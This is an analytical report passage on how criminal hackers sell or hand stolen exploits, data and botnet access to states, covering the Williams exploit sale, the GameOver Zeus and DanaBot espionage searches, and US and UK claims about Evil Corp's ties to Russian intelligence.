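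Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole eight exploits or parts of exploits from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker. He pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets in October 2025, and a judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026.

The broker was Operation Zero, a St Petersburg company run by Sergey Zelenyuk. Prosecutors had called it only "Company 3" in court, but CyberScoop reported that details read out at the plea hearing pointed to Operation Zero. The Treasury confirmed the name when it sanctioned the company on the day of the sentencing.

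Operation Zero began trading in 2021 and openly advertised bounties, including up to $4 million for ways to break into the messaging app Telegram and $20 million for tools to break into iPhones and Android phones, according to The Hacker News (2026). It also named the Russian government among its customers. A would-be seller could therefore learn, before stealing anything, that there was a buyer, roughly what it paid and who might end up with the exploit.

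According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams signed several written contracts with the broker. For each sale, he received an initial payment and then periodic payments for follow-on support. He sent the tools in encrypted form and was paid in cryptocurrency, which he spent on holidays, watches, jewellery and property.

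The later payments probably did much to make the arrangement work, because neither side could sue the other over stolen American weapons. A broker that pays in full at the start risks getting a tool that doesn't work, and a thief who hands over everything at once risks never getting the rest of his money. Instalments give the thief a reason to keep the tool working, and the broker has a reason to keep paying as long as it wants his help or his next delivery.

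It is less clear how much Williams earned. The US attorney said that he sold the tools "for up to $4 million". The Treasury referred to payments of millions of dollars, but the judge ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, along with cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods. The $4 million may include instalments that he never received. Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million, so even $4 million would be only about 11% of the loss. A low price may still tempt a thief, partly because he does not have to recover what the technology cost its owner.

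It is not clear whether Operation Zero knew who Williams was, according to ClearanceJobs (2026). If it did not, the broker was willing to pay an anonymous seller for secret American tools, presumably because it could test whether they worked. Testing would be difficult with something like a report from a secret meeting, whose value depends on who wrote it and whether it is true.

In a statement reproduced in HSToday's *Treasury Imposes Cyber Related Sanctions on Russian and UAE Individuals, Entities*, the Treasury said Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", but it did not identify the user. The company said it would sell only to customers outside NATO countries, and Zelenyuk had tried to sell exploits to foreign intelligence agencies. Russia is an obvious candidate, but the user may have been elsewhere, because Zelenyuk also set up a company in the United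 Arab Emirates to do business with countries in Asia and the Middle East.

Williams's guilty plea establishes that the tools reached the broker, but the public evidence does not establish that they reached a state. The FBI said that the broker's clients "include the Russian government", and the US attorney said that the tools "would have allowed Russia to access millions of digital devices", though neither said that Russia had received them.

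The tools Williams stole are nevertheless a closer comparison for stolen AI model weights than the Yahoo source code was, because Operation Zero wanted Trenchant's products themselves and could resell them. The comparison is still far from exact, because an open market in exploits already existed when Williams began stealing them. The Treasury says Operation Zero has also shown an interest in AI, but it describes an attempt to extract personal and other sensitive data that people had typed or uploaded into AI applications, rather than the models themselves.

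### Secret FSB documents for sale

Thieves also steal from intelligence services. In 2025 the New York Times obtained secret FSB documents that a crime group had advertised for sale.

An advertisement solves the problem that Wagenius couldn't, because the seller doesn't have to know any intelligence officers. Officers can see the offer and approach him without saying whom they work for. A foreign service that wanted the FSB's files could have posed as a private collector. But the FSB could also see the advertisement and start looking for the leak and the seller.

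The case shows that criminals do offer state secrets to anyone who wants them, and that such offers can reach people outside the criminal world. It does not show that a state bought anything. The buyer of an advertised file may be a spy, a rival criminal or a reporter, and it is impossible to tell which from the advertisement.

### Finding and trusting a state buyer

The table compares the cases on the points that matter most to a hacker trying to sell stolen data or access. A dash means there is too little information on that point.

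| Seller | Who made first contact | Buyer available before the theft? | Price | Delivery to a state shown? | How the seller came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagenius | Wagenius, by email | None known | — | No | Public extortion threats; arrested December 2024 |
| i-Soon | Agencies gave orders; firm also offered stolen data | Yes, at least 43 bureaus | About $10,000–$75,000 per mailbox | Alleged, not tried | Document leak in 2024; US charges in 2025 |
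| Yin and Zhou | — | Zhou allegedly acted as broker | — | Alleged in general terms | US charges in 2025; rewards offered for their arrest |
| Williams | Broker advertised for sellers | Yes, a broker | Up to $4 million for eight components | To the broker, admitted; to a state, no | FBI investigation; guilty plea in 2025 |
| Sellers of FSB documents | Sellers, by advertisement | — | — | No | — |

The sellers who did well had a buyer before they stole. i-Soon had government bureaus as customers, and Williams had a company that published its prices. Wagenius stole first and then wrote to a stranger, and there is no sign that he got anything for it. This fits the common-sense view that finding a trustworthy buyer may be harder for a thief than stealing the goods.

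These are only a handful of cases, though, and the sellers differ in other ways that could explain the results. Wagenius was about 20, and at the time he was publicly extorting his victims and searching Google for escape routes. A more careful hacker with the same phone records might have done better. His offer may also have been less attractive than it looks. AT&T had disclosed the theft in July, four months before he wrote, so any buyer would have known that American investigators were already looking for the people who had the data.

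These prices are a poor guide to what a state would pay for a large, one-off theft, such as an entire customer database, or for technology with no established price. i-Soon sold mailboxes one at a time, and Williams's eight components sold for an average of at most $500,000 each. A seller of something unusual would have few comparable sales to negotiate from and probably few bidders.

The table also does not show whether buyers' trust comes mainly from a relationship or from the goods. i-Soon's customers knew the firm and could order again, while Operation Zero may not have known Williams's name. A buyer can test an exploit or open a mailbox before paying. Strangers therefore seem able to sell goods that are easy to check, at least through a broker, while other secrets seem to need a seller the buyer has some reason to believe. Wagenius's phone records fall somewhere in between, because an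 intelligence service could check a sample against calls it already knew about, but only after answering his email.

Where the seller lives greatly affects how the case ends. The United States imprisoned Wagenius and Williams, but it has only charged Yin and Zhou and is still offering rewards for help catching them. A hacker protected by the country he sells to can keep selling after prosecutors learn his name, although sanctions may make it harder for him to travel or move money.

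The table's most serious problem is that it omits every undetected sale. A thief in Moscow who sold a database to an officer he already knew would probably leave no trace in American court records. If US intelligence learned of the sale from a spy or an intercepted message, it might keep quiet to protect the source. Quiet, successful sales are the most likely to be missing, so nobody can use these cases to estimate how often resale works.

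Failed attempts go unrecorded too. Prosecutors disclosed Wagenius's emails in a case over stolen phone records. If he had never threatened AT&T in public, his attempt might well have stayed secret. Many other hackers may have written to a foreign embassy or a supposed intelligence address and never received a reply. We can't tell from a few prosecutions whether more successes or more failures are missing from the record.

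## Espionage searches inside criminal botnets: GameOver Zeus and DanaBot

Prosecutors usually disclose only what a case requires, but the servers that criminals use to run a botnet can hold a fuller record, because they store the commands sent to infected computers and often the data that came back. Investigators have found that two Russian-led botnets built for bank fraud, GameOver Zeus and DanaBot, were also used against targets that suggest espionage. Nobody has shown publicly that a Russian agency received the results.

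### What investigators can read

Botnet malware contacts a server to receive commands and deliver stolen data. *GameOver ZeuS* (Sandee, 2015), a study for the Dutch security company Fox-IT, describes a control panel that listed the infected computers and let an operator search the passwords, keystrokes and web forms already collected from them. The operator could also write a command and choose which machines would run it, such as all those in one country.

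Investigators can often infer a command's purpose from the computers it was sent to. Most operators who installed CryptoLocker, the group's ransomware, sent the installation command only to computers in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. CryptoLocker existed only in English, so they were evidently choosing victims who could read the ransom demand.

Peterson, the FBI agent who investigated DanaBot, obtained copies of its servers with warrants and the help of foreign authorities. *Criminal Complaint* (Peterson, 2022) lists four kinds: servers that spread the malware, stored stolen data, issued commands, or relayed traffic to hide the others. Several of the criminals had also infected their own computers, either to test the malware or by accident, and the malware had copied their passwords and browsing history to the servers too. Peterson used data from one of these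 computers to trace an administrator called "Onix" to an online account that contained a photograph of his passport.

Investigators can learn little from such records about who received the results, and a search term does not show whether any infected computer held what the searcher wanted. If the data moves on to a server in a country that won't cooperate, investigators may be unable to trace it further.

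### Bogachev's botnets

In about 2005, Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian who called himself "Slavik" online, wrote the original Zeus malware, which became one of the most popular tools for robbing bank accounts. GameOver Zeus was a private version that he and his partners ran from September 2011 until police and security companies took it over at the end of May 2014. Their group, the Business Club, had more than 50 members and moved in the same circle as Maksim Yakubets, whom US officials later accused of working for the FSB. Sandee reports estimated losses of $100 million and thinks the true figure was higher.

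GameOver Zeus was a collection of up to 27 botnets on one network. Each had its own server for commands and stolen data, known as a backend, and most backends had a different person or group in charge. A few were for testing or hardly used. About 200,000 infections were active at any time. American officials estimated 500,000 to 1 million at the height of Bogachev's operations, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

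The group collected an estimated 20 to 30 terabytes of data between 2009 and 2014. With about 200,000 computers infected at any moment, a botnet built for theft will include some of interest to spies. If only one in a thousand belonged to someone in a ministry, an army or a defence company, there would have been 200 such computers.

### Searches for secret documents

Fox-IT found that someone had sent infected computers in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine commands to search for particular words and names. One botnet concentrated on Georgia and Turkey.

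Some of the searches were for people and included email addresses at Georgia's foreign intelligence service and interior ministry, the Turkish foreign ministry, and a specialised Turkish police unit. Sandee counted 106 Georgian entries and 11 Turkish ones. These totals seem to cover only names and contact details, because his separately published list of Turkish phrases has more than 50 items.

Other searches were for secrecy markings and political subjects. Sandee, Werner and Peterson (2015), in *Gameover Zeus*, translated a few of them for a security conference:

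- In Georgia, someone searched for "foreign intelligence", "russia secret" and "intelligence krasnodar". Krasnodar is a Russian region on the Black Sea.
- In Turkey, the searches included "counter intelligence", "militia camp syria" and "russian mercenaries syria".
- In Ukraine, they included "top secret", "security service of ukraine" and "federal security service", which is the FSB's own name.

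Whoever chose these search terms wanted to know what neighbouring governments had learned about Russia, a typical concern of a counterintelligence service. A bank thief could not easily make money from a report on Russian mercenaries in Syria.

Some of the Turkish searches seem to be the work of a foreigner who did not know the language well. Several use *gizlice*, which means "secretly", although a Turkish official would mark a secret document *gizli*. Whoever wrote them took some care, because many phrases appear both with and without Turkish letters, which would catch documents typed either way. The mistakes do not show who employed the writer.

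Sandee also found searches for information from members of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, and inferred that the motive was partly economic. Oil is important to the Russian state, but a private trader might also pay for advance news of OPEC's plans, so these searches fit a commercial customer better than any of the others do.

The searches probably predate GameOver Zeus. Fox-IT found the commands in 2013 and 2014, but concluded that operators had also run such searches on the previous version of the malware, which the group used from September 2010 to September 2011. If so, the searches continued for more than two years.

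The Ukrainian searches are harder to date. Sandee labels his list of Ukrainian keywords "2013", but also says that one botnet switched from bank fraud to spying in Ukraine after a more pro-Western government took power there, which happened in February 2014. Both could be true if a small effort grew after the change of government.

### What Bogachev must have known

Bogachev had more control over GameOver Zeus than any of its other users. To update the malware or change its settings, someone had to join the network and sign the order with a secret digital key. Sandee says Bogachev was the person who did this.

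The key does not show that Bogachev ran the searches himself, because each operator could send commands, apparently including searches, to his own infected machines through his control panel. But Bogachev would have had to be involved when the botnets changed versions. Many of the 27 botnets existed before September 2011, and the group moved their infected computers to GameOver Zeus by sending them an update. If the spying had already begun, as Fox-IT believes, he probably helped move it to the new system.

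Sandee relies mainly on the servers used for espionage. He says that Bogachev set them up and had full access to them, and concludes that Bogachev was quite likely involved in more than the crime ring. This seems right, because Bogachev might have overlooked a customer's unusual searches for a week, but probably not for two years, especially when the customer was looking for files about the FSB. However, Bogachev had also hired outside specialists to set up and secure various servers, so other people may have had access to them too.

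Fox-IT says that Bogachev had access to the espionage servers, but no published evidence confirms it. The conference slides show that one internet address appeared both in the records of an email account in Bogachev's name and in the log of an administrator who had signed in to a Business Club website. That website managed fraudulent transfers and the people who received them.

Sandee is more cautious about the Russian state. He suggests that Bogachev may have earned some protection through this work, which could help explain why nobody had arrested him, but says this "remains speculation". He describes no message from an intelligence officer, no payment and no delivery of files. Some later retellings are less careful about the details. Krebs on Security (2025), for instance, says that Bogachev created a custom version of Zeus just for spying, whereas Fox-IT described separate botnets running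 the ordinary malware.

### Officers looking over his shoulder

The New York Times' *Russian Espionage Piggybacks on a Cybercriminal’s Hacking* (2017) also reported searches aimed at the United States. At some point between March 2013 and February 2014, someone searched infected computers for English documents containing terms such as "top secret" and "Department of Defense". Brett Stone-Gross, an analyst who had studied the botnet, thought it highly likely that some of the computers belonged to government employees. Nobody knew whether the searches had found anything classified.

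According to the newspaper, while Bogachev was emptying bank accounts, Russian authorities appeared to be "looking over his shoulder" and searching the same computers themselves. The newspaper does not establish whether he had invited them. If he had, this was a handoff of access to his victims' computers; otherwise it was covert use, like Turla's use of old Andromeda infections.

Covert use seems less likely. Turla took over infections that their original owners had apparently abandoned, but Bogachev was running GameOver Zeus every day, and his group quickly noticed and blocked researchers' attacks on the network. Officers who wanted to hide from him for two years would also have been foolish to send their commands through servers he could read.

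It is harder to tell whether Bogachev let officers use the botnet or ran the searches for them. The lists of names included targets' nicknames and private email addresses, which a thief wouldn't normally have. This slightly favours the view that an agency supplied at least some of the search terms. But Bogachev's group had been copying people's passwords and messages for years, so it might have compiled the lists from its own stolen data.

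Bogachev may also have been working on his own initiative, hoping to sell what he found. But Wagenius's failed attempt shows how difficult it can be to find a state buyer after a theft, and a busy and very successful bank robber would be unlikely to keep up such a sideline for years without a buyer. The length of the operation therefore suggests that somebody was already interested in the results, though one of the other operators, rather than Bogachev, could have had the contact.

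The experts who spoke to the New York Times said there was no way to know who had ordered the searches, though they could see no motive except espionage. Two other pieces of evidence point to the FSB:

- The Ukrainian interior ministry's file on Bogachev described him as "working under the supervision of a special unit of the F.S.B." This is the most direct claim of a link. But the newspaper did not say what it was based on, and Ukraine was in conflict with Russia. If the line dates from after August 2015, it could even have come from press coverage of Fox-IT's findings.
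- Austin Berglas, a former FBI official, said that Bogachev's freedom was "the most powerful argument" that he was a Russian asset. But his freedom, like Belan's, is weak evidence of a bargain. Russian officials said that they had no grounds to arrest a man who had committed no crime on Russian territory.

The searches are better evidence than either. They covered several countries, followed events that mattered to Moscow and continued for years. The customer was probably a Russian agency, but this is an inference from the subjects of the searches.

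### DanaBot's second version

On 22 May 2025 American prosecutors unsealed charges against 16 people over DanaBot, malware sold on Russian-language forums since 2018. Customers paid $3,000 to $4,000 a month for the malware, the servers and technical support. Peterson identified about 40 customers active between 2018 and 2021. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California puts the damage at more than $50 million (*16 Defendants Federally Charged in Connection with DanaBot Malware Scheme*).

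The two alleged leaders, Aleksandr Stepanov and Artem Kalinkin, lived in Novosibirsk, Siberia. Kalinkin, known as "Onix", worked as an IT engineer for the state-owned gas company Gazprom, according to Krebs on Security. His job at a state company is not evidence of intelligence work. No court has tested the charges, and neither man was in custody when prosecutors announced them.

The U.S. Department of Justice describes two versions of DanaBot in the indictment. The "Criminal Variant" infected more than 300,000 computers. The "Espionage Variant" targeted military, diplomatic, government and non-governmental organisations, and prosecutors do not say how many computers it infected. News reports that mention the 300,000 infections alongside the spying can therefore mislead readers about the scale of the spying.

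By default, the espionage version of DanaBot recorded video of everything the victim did. It sent stolen data to separate servers, and the data ended up in Russia. According to the indictment, its users took diplomats' login details, financial transactions and daily correspondence, as well as summaries of one country's dealings with the United States. American investigators must have seen some of this data or a good description of it, but prosecutors do not say how.

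The list of countries with infected computers includes the United States, Britain and Germany, but also Belarus and Russia. Peterson found very few Russian computers among DanaBot's victims, and nearly all of them seemed to belong to the criminals or their customers. Hackers in Novosibirsk would take a serious risk by spying on official computers in Russia unless someone powerful had approved it. The targets may have been foreign embassies, which would make approval more plausible. Or the Russian infections may have been tests, as most of the others were.

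Prosecutors say that "unindicted co-conspirators" used the espionage version. A person can be unindicted because prosecutors don't know his name, have charged him elsewhere or prefer to keep quiet about him, so the phrase reveals little about who these people were. The indictment also uses it for "UICC No. 1", whose forum posts match those that Peterson attributes to Kalinkin, whom prosecutors had charged separately. Prosecutors didn't name an agency or charge anyone with espionage in this case, whereas in the Yahoo case they named two FSB officers and charged them with economic espionage.

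The developers seem to have known what the second version was for. Prosecutors say that Stepanov and UICC No. 1 created it and provided it to people for use against diplomatic and military targets. On 10 February 2021, UICC No. 1 made a document listing the email addresses of diplomats from many governments. Several of these diplomats' computers had been infected with the espionage version. The document may have listed people to attack or people the hackers had already reached. In either case, a developer was handling information about the spies' targets as well as leasing software to the spies.

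It is much less clear who the users were, but Russian intelligence is the most likely customer. Few private clients would want routine diplomatic correspondence from several countries, and another state's spies would probably not choose to keep it on a server in Russia. Still, a private intelligence firm could have ordered a similar version, because DanaBot's sellers were willing to do custom work. In March 2022 Stepanov advertised an "extended kit" with extra features at a negotiated price. At the normal rate, a year's subscription would have cost at most $48,000, less than i-Soon's top price for a single mailbox, though prosecutors do not say what anyone paid for the espionage version.

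Ordinary DanaBot customers stole official data too. In October 2019 someone used the malware to steal the login details of several police employees, and UICC No. 1 told a colleague that he had uploaded data about their department. Criminals can use police records for fraud or to find out about investigations, so the theft of official data does not by itself show that a state was involved. The separate version of DanaBot and its separate servers are better evidence of state involvement.

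### CrowdStrike's interpretation

Each DanaBot customer had a number, which the developers wrote into that customer's copy of the malware. The American security company CrowdStrike calls the computers infected under one number a sub-botnet, and says that sub-botnets 24 and 25 were for espionage. It cites the indictment for this, but the numbers do not appear there. CrowdStrike had helped the investigators, so it may have learned the numbers from its own tracking of the malware or from the government.

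CrowdStrike thinks the spying is evidence that DanaBot's operators were acting on behalf of Russian government interests, though it says it is "unclear how the collected data was used". It also argues that Russia's failure to prosecute the group suggests that the state uses the group as a proxy. That argument is open to the same objection as Berglas's argument about Bogachev.

Its other evidence is the use of DanaBot against Ukraine. On 2 March 2022, days after the full-scale Russian invasion, computers in sub-botnet 5 received an order to download a program that flooded the Ukrainian defence ministry's webmail server with traffic. Five days later the same sub-botnet attacked Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council. Such attacks are meant to make a website unusable and don't steal data, so there was none to pass to a state. A government could have ordered them, or a patriotic customer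 could have launched them. Sub-botnet 5 was also not one of the two that CrowdStrike associates with espionage, so the attacks are little evidence of who used those two.

### When the DanaBot spying began

Proofpoint, an American email security company, saw what it believes was espionage using DanaBot in October 2019 and January 2020. Someone posing as a Kazakh government body or as the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which was monitoring the conflict in Ukraine, sent a small number of emails to government, defence and non-governmental organisations. The wording of one email came from a public report on the OSCE's website. The attachments or links led to a password-protected file that installed DanaBot under customer number 25.

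Proofpoint never saw number 25 in any other campaign. It concluded with high confidence that the emails likely served Russian espionage aims, because the targets were few and carefully chosen, the subjects suited spying, and this form of the malware focused on gathering information. These reasons support calling the campaign espionage more strongly than they support attributing it to Russia, since other governments also want to read mail about Ukraine and Central Asia.

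Krebs on Security dates the second version to January 2021, a year after the last of Proofpoint's espionage emails. Citing the FBI, it reports that the first version was on sale from 2018 to June 2020. It also says the government alleges that the second went to people who used it against military and diplomatic computers. RFE/RL (2025) applies the 2019 and 2020 dates to the "Espionage Variant" itself and attributes them to researchers, so the dates probably came from Proofpoint and are not independent confirmation.

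Both dates can be right. A customer could have used number 25 for spying in 2019, and the developers could have built him a separate version, with its own servers, by January 2021. Or January 2021 may only be when the FBI first saw the espionage version. Neither charging document gives a start date for that version. The earliest dated act in the indictment that mentions it is the list of diplomats from February 2021.

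Someone was therefore probably spying with DanaBot by October 2019, and the special version probably existed by early 2021. Nobody has published evidence that Proofpoint's customer and the later users were the same people. If they were, they probably began with something close to the ordinary product and later asked for the special version.

### The two botnets compared

| Link in the handoff | GameOver Zeus | DanaBot |
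|---|---|---|
| Criminals carried out the intrusion | Yes | Criminals made the malware and servers; unnamed users allegedly did the spying |
| It yielded material a state wanted | Someone searched for it; no finds known | Yes, allegedly: diplomats' correspondence and login details |
| The material reached a state | Not shown | Not shown; the data went to a server in Russia |
| The state used it | Not shown | Not shown |

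There is better evidence of what the spies obtained through DanaBot, because prosecutors describe stolen diplomatic correspondence, while Fox-IT could only list what someone had searched for in GameOver Zeus. But GameOver Zeus is the clearer example of criminals' access being used for a state's purposes. Bogachev's group had infected most of its victims to rob them, and someone then searched some of the same computers for secrets, whereas DanaBot's spies seem to have chosen their victims from the start and sent them tailored emails.

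Whether DanaBot involved a handoff depends on who the unnamed users were. If they were intelligence officers, they broke into the computers themselves with software from criminals, and nobody had to give them stolen data. The officers would have been customers of a criminal business that made a special product for them. If the users were criminals working for an agency, a handoff must have come later, but nobody has described it.

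Better forensics might not fill the gap, because a conversation between a hacker and an intelligence officer is unlikely to be on the servers that run a botnet. Berglas told the New York Times about a different case, in which FBI agents were monitoring an infected computer. They were surprised to see a hacker they were investigating send a copy of his passport to someone they believed was a Russian intelligence agent. Berglas called it "the closest we ever came" and took it as a likely sign that the Russians were recruiting or protecting the hacker.

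## Government statements: Evil Corp and Russian intelligence

Intelligence agencies can sometimes intercept the conversations that botnet servers don't record, but rarely publish them. In December 2019 the US Treasury said that Maksim Yakubets, leader of the Russian hacking group Evil Corp, had been working for the FSB. In October 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency said that Russian intelligence had ordered the group to attack and spy on NATO countries.

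Neither government has published its evidence. Outsiders can still compare the wording of the two accounts, see which claims each government used as a legal basis for sanctions, and check a few details against other sources.

### A family business in Moscow

The National Crime Agency's paper *Evil Corp* (2024), written with help from the FBI and the Australian Federal Police, describes the group as resembling a traditional crime family. Yakubets ran it from Moscow with his brother Artem and two cousins, and his father Viktor had long-standing links to money laundering. The group worked together in offices and cafés, whereas most hacking groups operate mainly online.

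Yakubets had earlier managed the people who moved stolen money for Bogachev, the creator of GameOver Zeus. In 2014 he and other members of Bogachev's circle launched Dridex, malware that stole online banking passwords so the group could empty victims' accounts. They also rented parts of the Dridex botnet to other criminals. In mid-2017 they began using Dridex infections to install BitPaymer, their own ransomware, on the networks of large or prominent organisations.

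The National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024) says the group extorted at least $300 million, but does not explain how the agency arrived at the figure. The American estimate of over $100 million is lower partly because it covers only thefts that used Dridex.

The group split in 2019 after Yakubets fell out with Igor Turashev, one of its administrators. Yakubets carried on with his second-in-command, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, who had worked with him since about 2013.

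### The Treasury's claims about Yakubets

The Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp, 17 people and six Russian companies on 5 December 2019. *Russian National Charged with Decade-Long Series of Hacking and Bank Fraud* (2019) contains both the Treasury's statement and the Justice Department's announcement of criminal charges on the same day. The Treasury made three claims about Yakubets's work for the state:

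- As of 2017, he was working for the FSB.
- As of 2017, the Russian state had given him projects that included "acquiring confidential documents through cyber-enabled means" and carrying out other hacking operations.
- As of April 2018, he was "in the process of obtaining a license" to work with classified information.

"As of 2017" gives only one date when Yakubets was working for the FSB. He could have started years earlier and stopped soon afterwards. The second claim describes an assignment, and the Treasury did not say that he completed it. It also did not say that the documents were government secrets, and confidential documents can include a company's contracts.

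A hacker who merely paid officials to leave him alone would have no obvious need for a licence to handle state secrets, so Yakubets's application suggests a more formal relationship. But he also had business dealings with senior Russian officials, and a businessman hoping for government contracts might want the same licence. The Treasury did not say whether he got it.

All three claims were about Yakubets personally. The Treasury sanctioned the other 16 people for helping Evil Corp, and Evil Corp itself for stealing for "private financial gain". Money Laundering Watch's *Organization Excels at Niche Branding but Stumbles in Avoiding Enforcement* (2019), a law firm's summary for clients, omitted this distinction and described the US government as accusing "these cyber criminals" in general of working with Russia.

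The claims about the FSB were also separate from the criminal case. Prosecutors in Pittsburgh and Nebraska charged Yakubets with conspiracy, hacking and fraud against victims such as banks, a school district and a firearms manufacturer. The Record later wrote that he was "also charged with" helping the Russian government, but that accusation came from the Treasury, which can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury.

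The Record also reported that Yakubets had used his access to victims' computers to get the documents. If so, the case would resemble GameOver Zeus, where someone searched computers that criminals had already infected to commit fraud. The Treasury's phrase "cyber-enabled means" could also describe a new break-in at a target the FSB chose, which would have required only a skilled hacker and not an existing criminal botnet.

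### The British account

In 2024, the NCA said that Evil Corp's relationship with the Russian state went well beyond the usual "protection, payoffs and racketeering", and that before 2019 Russian intelligence services had tasked the group with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies.

| | US Treasury, December 2019 | NCA, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who worked for the state | Yakubets | Evil Corp |
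| Which agency | The FSB; some projects were for "the Russian state" | "Russian Intelligence Services" |
| When | As of 2017 | Before 2019 |
| Tasks | Getting confidential documents; other hacking operations | Cyberattacks and espionage |
| Targets | — | NATO allies |
| What the state received | — | — |
| Other ties | Applying for a licence to handle classified information | Contacts, or attempted contacts, with three agencies; help from a former FSB official |

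The accounts are compatible and may describe the same work. If Yakubets received an order in 2017, he would probably have used his own staff and software to carry it out, and officials could fairly say that the order went to the group. The NCA's only new information would then be the targets. The NCA could instead be describing other operations that the Americans left out in 2019 or did not yet know about.

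Neither government named a victim, a document or an operation. CrowdStrike's *International Authorities Indict, Sanction Additional INDRIK SPIDER Members*, written after the company had helped the NCA, calls the operations "unspecified". Even if both accounts are true, they show only that Russian intelligence gave Evil Corp tasks, not that the state received stolen material. Some of the work may not have involved theft, because cyberattacks can be purely disruptive.

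The NCA was most careful about the individual agencies. It wrote that Yakubets was "developing or seeking to develop" relationships with officials of the FSB, the SVR and the GRU. This wording could include failed attempts, so it leaves open the possibility that Yakubets worked for the FSB and only approached the other two.

Other official and press accounts were less careful:

- The UK government's *UK sanctions members of notorious ‘Evil Corp’ cyber-crime gang*, published by the Foreign Office at the same time, said that Yakubets had been "developing relationships" with the FSB and the GRU. It dropped the words "seeking to" and did not mention the SVR.
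- Bloomberg's *Russian Ransomware Gang Worked With Kremlin Spies, UK Says* reported that the gang had "cultivated close ties" with officials from all three agencies. It also said that the group had conducted the operations, whereas the NCA had said only that Russian intelligence assigned them.
- The Moscow Times' *Russia’s ‘Evil Corp’ Hackers Unmasked by Sweeping Sanctions* (2024) attributed the group to a family of hackers and "intelligence operatives", although the sanctions identified only one former intelligence officer.

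Bloomberg's second change is easier to defend than its first. The NCA ended its paper by saying that the Russian state had sometimes co-opted the group for its own hacking, which implies that at least some of the work took place. But nothing in the paper supports the claim that Yakubets succeeded in forming close ties with the SVR.

A group can also have a relationship with an agency without taking its orders. The NCA did not say which service had tasked Evil Corp, so its two sentences together do not show that the FSB, SVR and GRU each gave the group work.

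### Eduard Benderskiy

The former intelligence officer was Eduard Benderskiy, Yakubets's father-in-law. He had been a senior official in Vympel, an FSB special forces unit, and later owned private security companies that used its name. The NCA says he helped Evil Corp develop relationships with intelligence officials and, after the 2019 sanctions, provided senior members with security and made sure the Russian authorities did not pursue them.

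Radio Svoboda, RFE/RL's Russian service, had already discovered in December 2019 that Yakubets had married Benderskiy's daughter. Its article *Спутники, ракеты, кибербезопасность. Чем занят тесть хакера Максима Якубца* recounts this discovery and reports that Benderskiy had been in phone contact with Vadim Krasikov, who trained at a Vympel base before shooting a former Chechen commander dead in Berlin in 2019. Although the calls have nothing to do with hacking, they suggest that Benderskiy remained close to people who did secret work for the FSB.

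The Treasury gave more detail in October 2024, when it sanctioned Benderskiy and two of his companies. Crowdfund Insider's *Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control Sanctions Cybercriminals Evil Corp* (2024) reproduces long passages of its statement. The Treasury said that Yakubets had business dealings from at least 2016 with Aleksandr Tikhonov, a former commander of the FSB's special forces centre, and with government leaders including Dmitry Kozak. In 2019 Benderskiy helped arrange a deal involving Yakubets and Kozak that they expected to earn tens of millions of dollars a month. He also hosted a meeting between Yakubets and Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, to discuss contracts.

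These dates make it less clear that Benderskiy brought Yakubets into the state's service. CrowdStrike dates the marriage to 2017 and thinks Benderskiy's association with the group probably began then. But Yakubets was already doing business with Tikhonov in 2016. He may have met his father-in-law through the FSB, or he may have known Benderskiy for some time before the wedding.

The dealings also show that Yakubets could have met powerful officials without spying for them. Kozak and Gref were useful contacts for any rich Moscow businessman. The Treasury described contracts and profits but did not say that either man had asked for stolen data.

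Yakubets was already working for the FSB, but other Russian agencies can also make arrests, and he may have had reason to want a relative's protection from them. When the Justice Department announced the charges in 2019, it thanked law enforcement in several countries, including Russia, for assisting the two prosecutions. It did not say which Russian agency had helped, or when. The help may have dated from the original Zeus investigation, about ten years earlier.

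Benderskiy allegedly protected the group after 2019. The NCA dates the tasking to before 2019, and does not say that the group earned this protection by spying or that it continued to take orders afterwards. He may have acted only to help his son-in-law.

### What each government put in its legal documents

Officials can make a claim in a press release without relying on it to impose a sanction. They accept more responsibility for a claim when they include it in the formal grounds for the sanction, so whether it appears there gives some idea of how confident they are in it.

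Britain did not include the tasking claim in its grounds for sanctioning Yakubets. OFSI's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2024), issued by the British Treasury's sanctions office, gives reasons for sanctioning each of 16 people. The notice lists Benderskiy for facilitating the group's "connections and involvement with the Russian Intelligence Services". Yakubets's entry mentions his leadership, his malware and the group's attacks "for financial gain", but not the intelligence services.

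This omission is only weak evidence of doubt. British cyber sanctions can target hacking that causes economic loss, so the government could sanction Yakubets for his crimes alone, without having to defend a claim based on secret sources. The intelligence link would have been harder to leave out of Benderskiy's entry. That entry accuses him of malicious cyber activity in the same general terms as Yakubets's, but the only specific acts it describes are protecting the group and helping it deal with Russian intelligence.

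The US Treasury did rely on the claim when it sanctioned Yakubets in 2019, both for leading Evil Corp and for giving "material assistance" to the FSB. *Sanctions List Search*, the public database of the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, still links him to both organisations. By contrast, the official notice of the October 2024 sanctions links Vadim Pogodin, an ordinary member who took part in ransomware attacks in 2020, only to Evil Corp (OFAC, 2024).

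The claim that Yakubets personally helped the FSB therefore has firmer official backing than the claim that Russian intelligence tasked his whole group with operations against NATO allies. The second claim comes from the NCA's paper and press release.

### How far to believe them

The agreement between the two governments is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. The NCA helped with the American action in 2019, and the FBI helped with the British paper in 2024. Both governments wrote in October 2024 that Benderskiy had "leveraged his status and contacts", and their next sentences about him were also nearly identical. They were evidently working from shared text and probably from shared intelligence. If the original source was mistaken, both governments would have repeated the mistake.

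The NCA says that the paper draws on law enforcement intelligence, assessments by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reports from private companies, and public sources. It does not say which of these supports the tasking claim. The evidence could be strong, such as an intercepted order from an FSB officer, but the British claim could also rest partly on the US Treasury's 2019 statement, which was already public.

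CrowdStrike's support has a similar weakness. The company says the 2019 allegations are consistent with its view that Russian intelligence uses criminal hackers, but that view is about Russia in general. CrowdStrike does not describe any espionage by Evil Corp that it observed itself.

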